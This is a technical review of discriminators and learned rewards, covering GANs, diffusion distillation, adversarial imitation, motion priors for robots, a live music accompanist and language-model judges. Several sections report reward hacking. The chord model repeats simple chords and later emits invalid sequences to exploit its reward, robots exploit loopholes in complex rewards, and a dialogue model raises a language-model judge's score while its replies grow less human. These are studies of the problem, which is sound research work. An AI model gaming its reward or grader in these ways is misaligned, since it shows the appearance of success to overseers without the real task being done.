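Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, noticed that most images from the original StyleGAN had blobs resembling water droplets. Even when the final image seemed clean, there was a bright spot in the generator's feature maps, the grids of numbers that its layers pass on. The spot first appeared in grids of about 64 × 64 and grew stronger at higher resolutions. This puzzled the researchers, because the discriminator should have been able to detect such a consistent fault.

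Karras and colleagues traced the droplet to a step that normalises each feature map separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This erases information about how strong the maps are relative to each other. Suppose the 4,096 values of a 64 × 64 map have a standard deviation of 1. If the generator raises one of them to 640, the standard deviation rises to about 10, so normalisation shrinks all the others about tenfold. By varying the size of the spike, the generator can control the strength of the rest of the map. They proposed that the droplet is what remains of such a spike.

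Removing the normalisation made the droplets disappear completely. In StyleGAN2 they replaced it with a milder correction, which rescales the layer's weights using the standard deviation that the output would be expected to have, instead of measuring the actual output. If s_i is the strength that the chosen style gives to input map i and w_ijk are the layer's weights, the new weights are

w″_ijk = s_i w_ijk / √(Σ (s_i w_ijk)² + ε),

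where the sum runs over i and k for each output map j, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A single spike can't change this divisor, so producing one no longer helps.

FID on faces barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.39, which suggests that it was also nearly insensitive to the droplets. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers, rose from 0.399 to 0.425. Precision, here the share of generated images that resemble real ones, fell from 0.721 to 0.702.

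The droplets may not have been a failure of the discriminator. The droplet was missing in perhaps 0.1% of images, and those images were severely corrupted. If removing droplets made the rest of the picture worse, the generator would keep them even if the discriminator penalised them every time.

Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, gave a different account. StyleGAN adds random noise at each layer, and when they changed only this noise, the face stayed nearly the same but the droplet moved. They concluded that noise triggers the droplets and normalisation amplifies them. If a few values are much larger than the rest and make up a fraction α of a map, normalisation gives them a size of about

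√((1 − α)/α).

For 4 of the 1,024 values in a 32 × 32 map, that is about 16 standard deviations, so smaller spots become stronger.

But when Tan and colleagues trained StyleGAN without the noise, the droplets still appeared, so noise seems to affect where a droplet forms but not whether it does. Of the components they removed or replaced, only the normalisation made a difference, which agrees with Karras and colleagues. Amplification explains how a small spot becomes a large one, but not why images without a droplet are corrupted, so the earlier explanation explains more of the evidence.

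Similar artefacts have since appeared in other systems. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports them in an image-translation model and limits the parameters of the normalisation step to prevent extreme values. *VIVAT* (2025) describes them in image autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. Unusually large values at certain positions in the compressed code become bright spots, and one remedy is a loss that penalises values far from the mean. The paper also reports that giving the adversarial loss too much weight turned all the reconstructions yellowish.

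### Keeping a store of past outputs

A discriminator trained only on the generator's latest images can stop recognising earlier faults, and the generator can then bring them back. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* by saving old outputs. Their generator makes computer-rendered pictures of eyes look like photographs. A pixel loss keeps the changes small so that the direction of gaze stays the same, since the pictures were meant to train a gaze estimator.

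For each discriminator update, half of the generated images come from the current generator and half from a fixed-size store of earlier ones. After each step, some of the new images replace randomly chosen images in the store.

Without the store, obvious artefacts appeared around the corners of the eyes. A gaze estimator trained on those pictures had an average error of 12.2 degrees, compared with 7.8 degrees with the store. In a separate test of the full method, ten people correctly distinguished the refined pictures from real photographs in only 51.7% of trials, close to guessing. They had been correct in 81% of trials with the original rendered pictures.

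The portrait example shows how a store can stop the networks from cycling. Suppose the generator has switched from making only smiling portraits to making only unsmiling ones. If the store still holds the old smiling portraits, half of the generated portraits shown to the discriminator are smiling, the same share as in the real data. The discriminator's best score is then 0.5 for both kinds, so training doesn't push the generator back towards smiling portraits. But it also doesn't push the generator to fix its current output, which still contains no smiles, because the discriminator is comparing the real data with a mixture of old and new outputs instead of with the current output alone.

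A store of earlier generated images also can't help with a signal that the discriminator never detected. Utz and colleagues trained their CycleGAN with a store of 50 images, and the unmodified version still hid information.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that a single strong discriminator for the whole image led the generator to exaggerate certain features. When they replaced it with a patch discriminator, as in pix2pix, artefacts around the edge of a generated hand disappeared in their example.

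### Augmentation and pretrained features

If a discriminator has memorised its training photographs, developers can use augmentation. They apply random changes, such as shifts, rotations or different colours, to both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them, so it rarely receives exactly the same photograph twice. An adaptive version from 2020 starts without augmentation and increases it until a measure of overfitting reaches a chosen level.

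Augmentation that is too strong can hide the generator's faults. Suppose every portrait, real or generated, is randomly turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The discriminator then can't detect whether the generator's portraits were upright before they were turned. If only 40% of portraits get this random turn, 70% of the real ones stay upright and 10% face each of the other three directions. The generator can match these proportions only by making all its portraits upright.

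Augmentation of this kind mainly addresses memorisation, so there is little reason to expect it to remove frequency traces. Schwarz and colleagues used the adaptive version when they continued training on the small dog dataset. Even with the spectral discriminator, their classifier reached 66%. They suggested designing augmentation specifically for high-frequency artefacts. Such augmentation would have to avoid blurring the signal it was meant to expose.

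Another option is to build the discriminator on features from a network trained for a different task, such as recognising objects. The discriminator then doesn't have to learn what edges, fur or eyes look like from a small set of photographs, but it misses whatever those features don't capture. For example, networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely more on texture than shape, while people rely strongly on shape.

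Karras and colleagues describe two generators of cat pictures that both had an FID of 8.53, with similar precision and recall, yet one produced recognisable cat shapes more often. The features used to compute those scores apparently gave too little weight to this difference. The example concerns evaluation rather than training, but a discriminator on frozen features could have the same weakness, though its trainable layers might use information that FID's formula discards. Fréchet hacking, which exploited fixed features, is a more direct warning.

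### Retraining the discriminator or rewriting the rule

Hand-written rules also have gaps, such as GMSD's perfect score for uniform distortion, and each gap remains until somebody notices it and changes the rule. A discriminator can close a gap by training further on the faulty images.

Further training only helps if the discriminator can represent the difference between real and generated images. One that judges patches of 70 × 70 pixels can't compare the reflections in two eyes 200 pixels apart, however many mismatched portraits it trains on. A hand-specified part can sometimes make up for this limitation. Schwarz and colleagues chose the spectrum as the input to a second discriminator, which then learned from it. The low-pass filter for CycleGAN was cruder, but it blocked a signal that continued training of the discriminators had not removed.

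The missing nuclei are a harder case because a microscope image with one nucleus can be realistic. A discriminator that receives only the image therefore has no basis for rejecting it, even after more training. The discriminator would also need the mask, as in pix2pix, but pix2pix learns from matched pairs, and CycleGAN was designed for data without them.

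## Do diffusion models make the discriminator unnecessary?

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and its basic training uses no discriminator. Lu (2026), a textbook on generative models, calls diffusion models the driving force behind the best current systems. But several well-known diffusion systems still use a discriminator, either to train the network that produces the final pixels or to make generation faster.

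### Learning to predict noise

The standard training method comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a real image x₀ from the training set.
2. Draw a noise level t between 1 and 1,000, and a noise image ε whose pixels are independent values from a bell curve.
3. Mix the two to get x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.
4. Run the network on x_t and t to get its estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t), and change its parameters slightly to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

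The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first level to about 0.00004 at the last, where the image is practically pure noise. The correct answer in the fourth step comes from a random number generator, so nobody has to list what makes an image realistic, and no second network has to evaluate the output.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works down through the levels:

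x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t z.

Here α_t is ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}, z is fresh noise and σ_t is its strength. Each step removes a little of the predicted noise, and every step except the last adds back a smaller amount.

Squared error made image-restoration networks produce blur, because the answer that minimises it is an average of the possible images. A diffusion model's best noise prediction is also an average, but the program uses it to take only a small step before predicting again. Suppose a pixel is black (−1) or white (1) with equal probability. When √ᾱ_t is 0.71 and the noisy pixel has the value 0.5, the original was white with a probability of 80%, so the average of the possible originals is a light grey of 0.61. When √ᾱ_t has risen to 0.95, the same noisy value means the original was almost certainly white. The average becomes sharper as the noise falls,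 and the final pixel is black or white, depending on the random noise.

The prediction is also approximately −√(1 − ᾱ_t) times the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of real images after noise of level t is added. This gradient, called the score, gives the direction in which the probability density of a noisy image increases fastest.

### Why diffusion models cover more of the data

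A GAN's generator learns only from images it already produces, but in diffusion training every real image enters the loss directly. If half of the real portraits show people smiling, half of the noisy inputs come from those portraits, and a network that never reconstructed smiles would keep making errors on them. Diffusion also trains a single network on a loss with fixed targets, which rules out the oscillation that can occur when two networks train against each other.

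Ho and colleagues derive their loss from an upper bound on the average of −log q(x) over real images, where q(x) is the probability that the model produces x. For a model that never produces smiles, this average is infinite, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22. As with GANs, the choice of divergence is only part of the explanation.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) states that diffusion models don't suffer from mode collapse as GANs do. But their measured advantage over a good GAN can be small, as in the earlier comparison of their recall with R3GAN's.

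### What people still choose by hand

Ho and colleagues started from a variational bound that gives each noise level its own weight, but their final loss weights all levels equally. The weights matter because a real network has to divide limited capacity among the levels, whereas an unlimited network could learn the best prediction for each level under either weighting. With their settings, the original weights count an error at the second-lowest noise level about 27 times as heavily as the same error at the highest, so the network would use much of its capacity on noise that is barely visible.

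Equal weights lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 13.51 to 3.17. They also made the model slightly worse at encoding the data, raising the upper bound on bits per colour value from 3.70 to 3.75. Ho and colleagues preferred equal weights because the loss was simpler and the samples were better. That preference is a human judgement about which errors matter.

People also choose the space in which to measure the error. Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder to compress images, for instance from 512 × 512 pixels to a 64 × 64 grid of codes. The diffusion model then learns to remove noise from the codes, which takes much less computation. But equal errors in the codes can affect the picture very differently. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) adds a loss on features inside the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns codes back into pixels. This improved FID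 by 6% to 20%.

### The discriminator inside the autoencoder

Rombach and colleagues use both older approaches to train the autoencoder in their latent diffusion model. They combine a network-feature loss with a patch discriminator like the one in pix2pix, because pixel errors alone would make the reconstructions blurry. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model of this kind.

The discriminator never scores the diffusion model's output, but it helps train the decoder that produces every final image. The diffusion model mainly determines the picture's content and layout, while the decoder supplies the fine detail. Mode collapse is less of a danger than in an ordinary GAN, because the decoder is trained to reproduce a particular image. The decoder's artefacts, such as the bright spots that *VIVAT* describes, can still appear in the finished pictures.

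### Classifier-free guidance

Most users want an image of something in particular, so the network also receives a label or caption c. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, remove the label from a random share of the training examples, with 10% or 20% working best. The same network can then predict noise with or without a label, and generation combines the two predictions:

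ε̃ = (1 + w) ε_θ(x_t, c) − w ε_θ(x_t).

The guidance strength w exaggerates whatever difference the label makes. The result is roughly a sample from a distribution proportional to

p(x|c) p(c|x)^w,

so it favours images whose label is easy to recognise. Suppose half of all husky photographs are close-ups, which are identifiable as huskies with a probability of 0.9, and half show a distant dog, with a probability of 0.3. With w = 1, 75% of the generated images are close-ups. With w = 4, 99% are.

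Ho and Salimans measured the effect on small ImageNet pictures:

| Guidance strength w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 1 | 12.60 | 170.1 |
| 4 | 26.22 | 260.2 |

A little guidance improved both scores, but more of it raised the Inception score and worsened FID. Ho and Salimans report that individual images looked better but the set became less varied. Strong guidance also produced saturated colours. Part of the rise in the Inception score is expected because that score, like guidance, favours images that are easy to label.

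*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the same effect on artificial two-dimensional data, where guidance removed outliers but crowded the samples into the centre of the distribution. A model that covers its training data well can therefore still lose variety when the guidance weight w is too high.

### Score distillation and alternative explanations

Score distillation uses a trained diffusion model as the objective for training something else, often a 3D scene. A program renders an image of the scene, adds noise to it, and runs the diffusion model on the noisy image and a caption to predict the added noise. It then uses the difference between the predicted and added noise to update the scene.

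Without guidance, this method looks for pictures that have a high probability after smoothing with noise. Theis argues that it should fail as other high-probability rules do. If the data followed a bell curve, for example, the best picture would be the average one, which tends to be unrealistic. He attributes the method's success to guidance. With guidance strength v, training raises

(1 + v) log p_t(z|y) − v log p_t(z).

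When v is large, this is close to v log(p_t(z|y)/p_t(z)). The denominator, p_t(z) = Σ p(y) p_t(z|y), is a mixture over all possible captions. The signal therefore compares one explanation of the picture with many alternatives, much as the universal critic does. In support, Theis notes that the method's inventors got blurry scenes without guidance and their best results with very large weights.

The resemblance is limited. By Bayes' theorem, p_t(z|y)/p_t(z) equals p(y|z)/p(y), so for a given caption the ratio measures how clearly the picture matches it. The alternatives are pictures with other captions, whereas the universal critic's alternatives also include processes that produce fakes. A picture with exaggerated colours could match its caption very clearly, which may be why score distillation tends to produce oversaturated pictures. Theis suggests choosing the alternatives more deliberately.

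### Why discriminators returned for fast generation

Running a large network 25 or 50 times for one image is slow. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" model in fewer steps. The simplest approach gives both the same starting noise and penalises the squared difference between their outputs. According to *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025), students trained this way produce very blurry images when run for only a few steps, partly because they can't reproduce the teacher's sharp changes from one kind of image to another.

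*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) added a discriminator that compares the student model's images with real ones, while score distillation from the teacher model preserves the structure of the student's images. The paper reports that its student, released as SDXL-Turbo, outperformed the diffusion model SDXL while using four steps instead of 50.

*SDXL-Lightning* (2024) points out that an adversarial loss alone doesn't make the student cover all the modes. The discriminator accepts any realistic image, so the student can turn many different starting noises into similar pictures. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) explains that SDXL-Lightning's discriminator also receives the noisy image that the student started from, so it can check whether the teacher would reach the same output from there. The final fine-tuning drops this extra input. *NitroFusion* (2024) lists reduced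 diversity and unstable training among the drawbacks of adversarial distillation.

Distribution matching distillation, also from 2023, began without a discriminator. It trains a second diffusion model on the student's own images and moves each image in the direction

s_real(x) − s_fake(x),

where s_real is the teacher's score and s_fake is the score of the student's distribution. This lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(q ‖ p), which penalises unrealistic images more than missing ones.

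*Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) notes that a discriminator estimates the same difference indirectly. For an optimal discriminator, log[D/(1 − D)] equals log p − log q, and its gradient is the difference between the two scores. So the method replaces the discriminator with another network that must also be updated as the generator changes. In the second version, *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024), this network was updated five times for each generator update. That version also added an ordinary discriminator, trained for SDXL on 500,000 real images.

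### Adversarial post-training for video

Lin and colleagues at ByteDance went further and dropped the teacher from the main stage of training. They first used squared error to distil a diffusion model for images and video into a one-step generator, which produced blurry output. They then trained this generator against a discriminator that compared its output with real data. The generator and discriminator each had 8 billion parameters. The adversarial stage took only 300 generator updates for video and 350 for images, after which image quality started to fall.

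Training collapsed quickly without a penalty on the discriminator. The exact R₁ penalty was impractical because standard software for large models couldn't compute it, so they used

λ ‖D(x) − D(x + noise)‖²

on real examples x. Like R₁, this penalises steep changes in the discriminator's score near real data. Without it, the discriminator separated real from generated images perfectly and the generator produced plain coloured panels.

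The finished model generates two seconds of 1280 × 720 video in one step. Raters compared its output with the original model's 25-step output. The preference score is the share of comparisons the finished model won minus the share it lost. For one-step video, the score was +10.4% for visual fidelity, which includes detail, colour and realism, but −38.5% for the structure of objects and bodies. With two steps, the scores were +32.3% and −31.3%.

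Lin and colleagues attribute the gain in fidelity to the real training data. The original diffusion model relies on guidance, which often overexposes its images and makes them look synthetic. Training with the discriminator brought the colours closer to those of real photographs. To investigate the structural faults, they gradually changed the starting noise of the one-step image model. As its output changed from one kind of picture to another, malformed objects often appeared midway, whereas the diffusion model switches more abruptly. The raters did not score variety, so their preferences don't show whether the one-step model's images became less varied.

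Later work generates video in successive pieces. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes a follow-up by Lin and colleagues that produces one compressed frame per run of the network, fast enough for live streaming. Errors can build up because each piece depends on the earlier ones. *AAD-1* (2026) therefore precedes adversarial training with a warm-up phase that brings the first predictions close enough to real video for the discriminator to provide a useful gradient.

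### How many steps make a discriminator worthwhile?

*GAS* provides a direct comparison. It leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains only the schedule of noise levels and the formula that combines the network's predictions. The basic loss compares the result with the full model's output from the same noise. The adversarial version adds R3GAN's paired loss, with images from the full model as the "real" examples. On small FFHQ faces, the FIDs were:

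| Runs of the network | Without discriminator | With discriminator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10.70 | 7.86 |
| 6 | 4.49 | 3.79 |
| 8 | 2.96 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.66 |

The full model achieved an FID of 2.60. The discriminator helped considerably with four runs and hardly at all with ten. Since FID combines quality and variety, these figures don't show which of the two improved.

### Which released systems use a discriminator?

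Many openly available fast image models have documented adversarial training. Lin and colleagues compared several of them, each using one step, with the 25-step diffusion model it came from:

| Model | What the discriminator uses as a reference | Visual fidelity | Structure | Match to text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL-Turbo | Real images | −80.1% | −14.9% | −1.2% |
| SDXL-DMD2 | Real images | −9.3% | −16.8% | −4.6% |
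| SDXL-Lightning | The teacher's steps | −7.7% | −15.1% | −17.4% |
| SDXL-Hyper | The teacher's steps | −8.8% | −12.3% | −2.1% |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo | Images made by the teacher | −94.4% | −30.1% | −20.4% |
| Lin and colleagues' model | Real images | +37.2% | −13.1% | −8.1% |

All six models lost structure when generating in one step, so a discriminator did not fully replace the repeated denoising. Each score is relative to the model's own starting point, and the starting points differed. At 25 steps, raters preferred SD3.5-Large to Lin and colleagues' diffusion model on visual fidelity by 36.2 points, and preferred Lin and colleagues' model to SDXL by 12.1 points. SDXL-Turbo was at a disadvantage because it produces smaller images than the others.

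Published video examples include Lin and colleagues' model and OSV, which turns a still image into a clip. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* reports that OSV's discriminator uses real videos at first and the teacher's videos later.

These papers cover open models and research systems, so they don't show what the leading commercial image and video generators use. Even when a developer calls a system a diffusion model, the term may refer only to the denoising network and not to how the decoder or a faster version was trained.

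## Can a discriminator replace hand-written rewards for movement, music and text?

An image generator learns from how its discriminator's score changes with each pixel. This doesn't work for a walking robot or a language model. The robot's next position depends on friction and impacts that the training program usually can't differentiate, and one word can't change gradually into another.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem through trial and error. The generator, called a policy in this field, takes an action, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. This doesn't require calculating how the reward depends on the action, so a discriminator's output can serve as the reward.

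### Adversarial imitation

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) sets out the standard method. The method starts with demonstrations, which are records of an expert's states and actions.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a network to predict the expert's action in each state. But a small mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the network has no examples to follow, so the mistakes accumulate. An older alternative infers a cost function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy to minimise it. Some versions limited the cost to a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, and one of them matched the expert's average for each feature, much as the texture programs matched a list of statistics. Ho and Ermon point out that these methods generally fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour unless someone designs the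 features very carefully.

Their method uses a discriminator instead. D(s, a) is its estimate of the probability that action a in state s came from the generator, the reverse of the convention for images. The two networks compete over

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

The first average is over the generator's behaviour and the second is over the expert's. H(π) measures how random the generator's choices are, and λ was zero in all but one of the tasks. Training repeats three steps:

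1. Run the generator and record what it does.
2. Change the discriminator's parameters slightly to raise the expression above.
3. Treat log D as the cost of each action, and make actions more probable if they lead to a low total cost. Keep the change small, because the estimates are noisy.

The total in the third step includes later costs, so a stride that looks expert but ends in a fall counts against the generator. With the best possible discriminator, the method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of states and actions, as a GAN does for images.

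Ho and Ermon tested a discriminator-based reward on nine simulated control tasks. The generator almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Predicting the expert's actions directly never reached more than 60% of the expert's performance on that task. On a simulated four-legged "ant", the methods with hand-chosen features did worse than random actions. Direct prediction did better than the generator on one simple reaching task.

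These results concern skill more than realism. The experts were trained policies, and performance was measured with the cost function used to train them. The method also needed about as much trial and error as training an expert from scratch.

### Hand-written rewards for natural movement

People recognise a natural walk easily but find it hard to say what makes it natural. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) lists the terms that animators usually add to a reward, such as symmetry, stability and low effort. These don't suit every movement. A limping character shouldn't move symmetrically, and standing still takes the least effort, so designers have to balance an effort penalty against a reward for progress, and may have to do so again for each new task.

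Rewards for foot contact can go wrong in a similar way. To stop a robot from shuffling, a designer might reward it for the time its feet spend in the air, but the robot could collect the reward by holding up one leg.

Hand-written rewards can cause problems when they have too few terms or too many. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports that with too few terms, simulated robots often learn physically infeasible movements that fail in the real world. Engineers respond by adding terms that encourage plausible behaviour. But *PALo* (2025), a paper on four-legged robots, warns that very complex rewards can also produce unstable or unnatural movement, because the robot may exploit loopholes in them.

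Another approach is to have the character track a recording of a real person or animal. The reward depends on the pose error, the difference between the character's joints and those in the recording at the same moment. This can produce high-quality movement, but the program needs a way to select which moment of which recording to compare. A timer is enough for one clip, but developers usually need a separate planner to choose among dozens. The error formula is also hand-written, and it is difficult to find one that works equally well for a crawl and a backflip.

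A character usually only needs to move in the style of the recordings, and tracking them exactly is often the wrong goal. For example, a recorded walk across a flat studio doesn't contain the right pose for stepping over a particular gap.

### Adversarial motion priors

Peng and colleagues split the reward in two:

r = w_G r_G + w_S r_S.

The task reward r_G is simple and hand-written, such as a score for moving in the right direction at the right speed. The style reward r_S comes from a discriminator called an adversarial motion prior (AMP). Each reward had a weight of 0.5 in all the paper's tasks.

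Motion capture records how a body moved but not the forces that moved it, so the discriminator can't compare actions. It judges pairs of consecutive states instead. Its loss is

E_real[(D − 1)²] + E_gen[(D + 1)²] + (w/2) E_real[‖∇D‖²].

The first two terms train it to output 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the character's. The third is the R₁ penalty from image GANs, here with w = 10. The style reward is

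r_S = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²],

which is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0 and 0 when D = −1. If the character's movement matched the recordings exactly, the best discriminator would output 0 everywhere, so a perfect imitator earns 0.75.

Peng and colleagues also train the discriminator on a store of the character's earlier movements, as Shrivastava and colleagues did with pictures of eyes. The gradient penalty mattered most for stability. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the finished movements had visible faults.

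People still decide what the discriminator receives. Here it received the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angle and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. When Peng and colleagues left out the velocities, a character that should have learned to roll tended to hold one fixed pose on the ground, even though two consecutive poses already indicate how fast a joint is moving.

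### What the characters learned

The largest collection of recordings had 434 seconds of motion, in 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running. A simulated person trained on it walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, although nobody had labelled the clips or written a rule for changing gait. It scored 0.90 out of 1 for following the requested speed and direction. The variety in the data had a large effect, since the score was 0.46 with walking clips alone and 0.63 with running clips alone.

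Other characters combined movements that never occurred together in the recordings. One, trained on separate clips of walking and punching, learned to walk up to a target and punch it. Another tucked into a roll when it fell forwards, which got it back on its feet sooner, although no clip showed that recovery.

Characters trained on the task reward alone reached comparable task scores, but their movement was much less lifelike, so the task reward didn't measure realism.

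Peng and colleagues also compared AMP with tracking by training characters to imitate one clip at a time. The table gives the average error in joint position, after adjusting for differences in timing:

| Movement | Tracking | AMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Crawl | 4.4 cm | 4.9 cm |
| Run | 2.8 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Spin | 6.3 cm | 4.7 cm |
| Side-flip | 19.1 cm | 12.4 cm |
| Front-flip | 27.8 cm | 42.5 cm |

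Tracking had lower pose error than AMP for 18 of 20 movements, partly because tracking optimises something close to pose error, whereas AMP's discriminator doesn't require the character to follow the clip in order. Peng and colleagues consider the quality comparable and call AMP's movements nearly indistinguishable from the recordings. But their evidence is pose error and video, and a test with viewers would have been more convincing.

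The AMP character never learned the front-flip and instead shuffled forwards to avoid falling. Tracking can prevent this by ending an attempt as soon as the pose strays too far from the clip, but AMP can't do the same because it has no particular pose to compare with.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that AMP, like many GANs, is prone to mode collapse. Given a large and varied set of clips, the character may imitate only a few and ignore others that would suit the task better. The task reward can counteract this when the task requires varied movement, as it did when the character had to match target speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. But if one gesture from a recording is enough for the task, the reward doesn't encourage the character to use the others.

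### Motion priors on real robots

Escontrela and colleagues used the method on a real four-legged robot. They learned the style reward from a few seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd, and combined it with a simple task reward in place of the usual long list of reward terms. The robot moved energy-efficiently and switched naturally between gaits, and the behaviour it learned in simulation worked on the physical machine.

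A robot can't reproduce a dog's movement exactly, because its legs and weight are different. A good enough discriminator could therefore always tell them apart, and the divergence could never reach zero. Peng and colleagues had the same mismatch between actors and simulated bodies, and found that the discriminator was still a useful guide. Resembling a dog is useful to a robot mostly because natural movement tends to be safe and efficient. *PALo* also adopts adversarial motion priors, to avoid specifying every reward term by hand.

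### A live accompanist that repeated its chords

In musical accompaniment, the chords should fit the melody, which is an easier objective to state than natural movement. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play chords alongside a musician in real time, without knowing which note comes next.

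The model first learned to predict chords by training on a collection of songs. Published songs contain few wrong notes, so the model got little practice at recovering from a bad guess, which it needs to do in live playing. Wu and colleagues therefore continued training with reinforcement learning, in which the model accompanied melodies and received a reward at the end of each one.

The reward for fit came from trained networks, some of which measured how well the chords and melody matched and some of which estimated whether they belonged to the same song. People chose these criteria, and added four written penalties:

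- output that breaks the format for chords
- silence in more than 4% of the time steps while the melody is playing
- stopping before the melody ends
- playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

With this reward alone, the model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. One musician complained that an earlier system trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The repetition penalty didn't prevent this monotony because alternating between two chords never triggers it.

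### Adding a discriminator and slowing it down

Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that receives only the chords. It learns to distinguish chord sequences in the song collection from the model's own, and contributes a reward of

R_adv = −log(1 − D(y)),

where D(y) is its estimate of the probability that the sequence y is real. The total reward is the sum of this, the reward for fit and the penalties. Playing the same two chords now costs the model some of its reward for realism, while a varied progression that ignores the melody loses reward for fit.

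If the discriminator improves too quickly, the model can't raise its reward no matter what it plays. Wu and colleagues prevented this with a two-phase schedule. During the first 200 model updates, they updated the discriminator once every five model updates. After that, they updated it only when the average of R_adv over the last three updates exceeded 1.0, which roughly means the discriminator gave the model's chords a 63% chance of being real. Over 1,000 model updates, they updated the discriminator 40 times in the first phase and only 27 times in the second.

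They then tested four versions on melodies the model hadn't trained on. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord. Variety is an estimate of how many distinct kinds of progression a set of outputs contains.

| Chords from | Harmony, test songs | Variety, test songs | Harmony, new collection | Variety, new collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
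| Earlier reinforcement learning system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| New system without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| New system with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety on the test songs and all of it on the new collection, without reducing harmony. The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because those systems differ only in the discriminator. The effect was similar with another reinforcement learning algorithm, where variety on the test songs rose from 16.9 to 26.6. Harmony stayed far below that of the original songs, but the composers of those songs could consider the whole melody when choosing each chord.

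Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the systems, without knowing which was which. The system with the discriminator had the highest average rating on all three questions. It scored significantly higher than the earlier reinforcement learning system on speed of adaptation and the musicians' sense of control. The earlier system had trained on fewer songs, so the discriminator may not explain the whole difference.

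The written rules were still necessary with the discriminator. When Wu and colleagues removed all four penalties, the model exploited the reward in a new way, by producing sequences that weren't valid chords. In principle a discriminator could learn to reject these, since real songs never contain them, but this one didn't prevent them. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony on the test songs back to 0.488 and variety to 25.1, both slightly below the full system.

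More weight on either part didn't help. Doubling the penalties lowered harmony to 0.475, and doubling the discriminator's reward lowered it to 0.456.

### Checklists for machine writing

For text, modern hand-written lists describe habits that give away a language model. Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain one called "Signs of AI writing", which includes stock phrases and inflated claims of importance. Antislop, a 2025 project, identifies words and phrases that a model uses far more often than people do, then blocks them as the model writes or trains the model to avoid them.

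Such lists help an editor see why a passage sounds artificial, but they are limited as an objective. If a model replaces a banned phrase with a new one that it overuses just as much, a count of the banned phrase will still show success. Testing whether the text has become more realistic requires readers or a comparison with human writing.

### Exploiting a language model as judge

Developers can describe what they want and have a language model grade the results, rather than write rules for particular phrases. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tested this on everyday conversations. A small language model read the start of a conversation and had to produce what the person said next.

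A second copy of the same model acted as judge, comparing each reply with what the person had really said. It gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for similar meaning and one for including all the information. Gandhi and colleagues had also wanted to reward similar style and intention, the qualities closest to realism, but the judgments of even the strongest model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations of only about 0.35 with people's judgments of these.

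The total score rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 out of 2. It reached about 1.8 when the model could write out some reasoning before replying. But the replies became less human. The table shows the average log-probability that each model gave to the real replies, where a number closer to zero is better, and how often two human annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one:

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
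| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | Never |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | Never |
| Predicting real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Predicting real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

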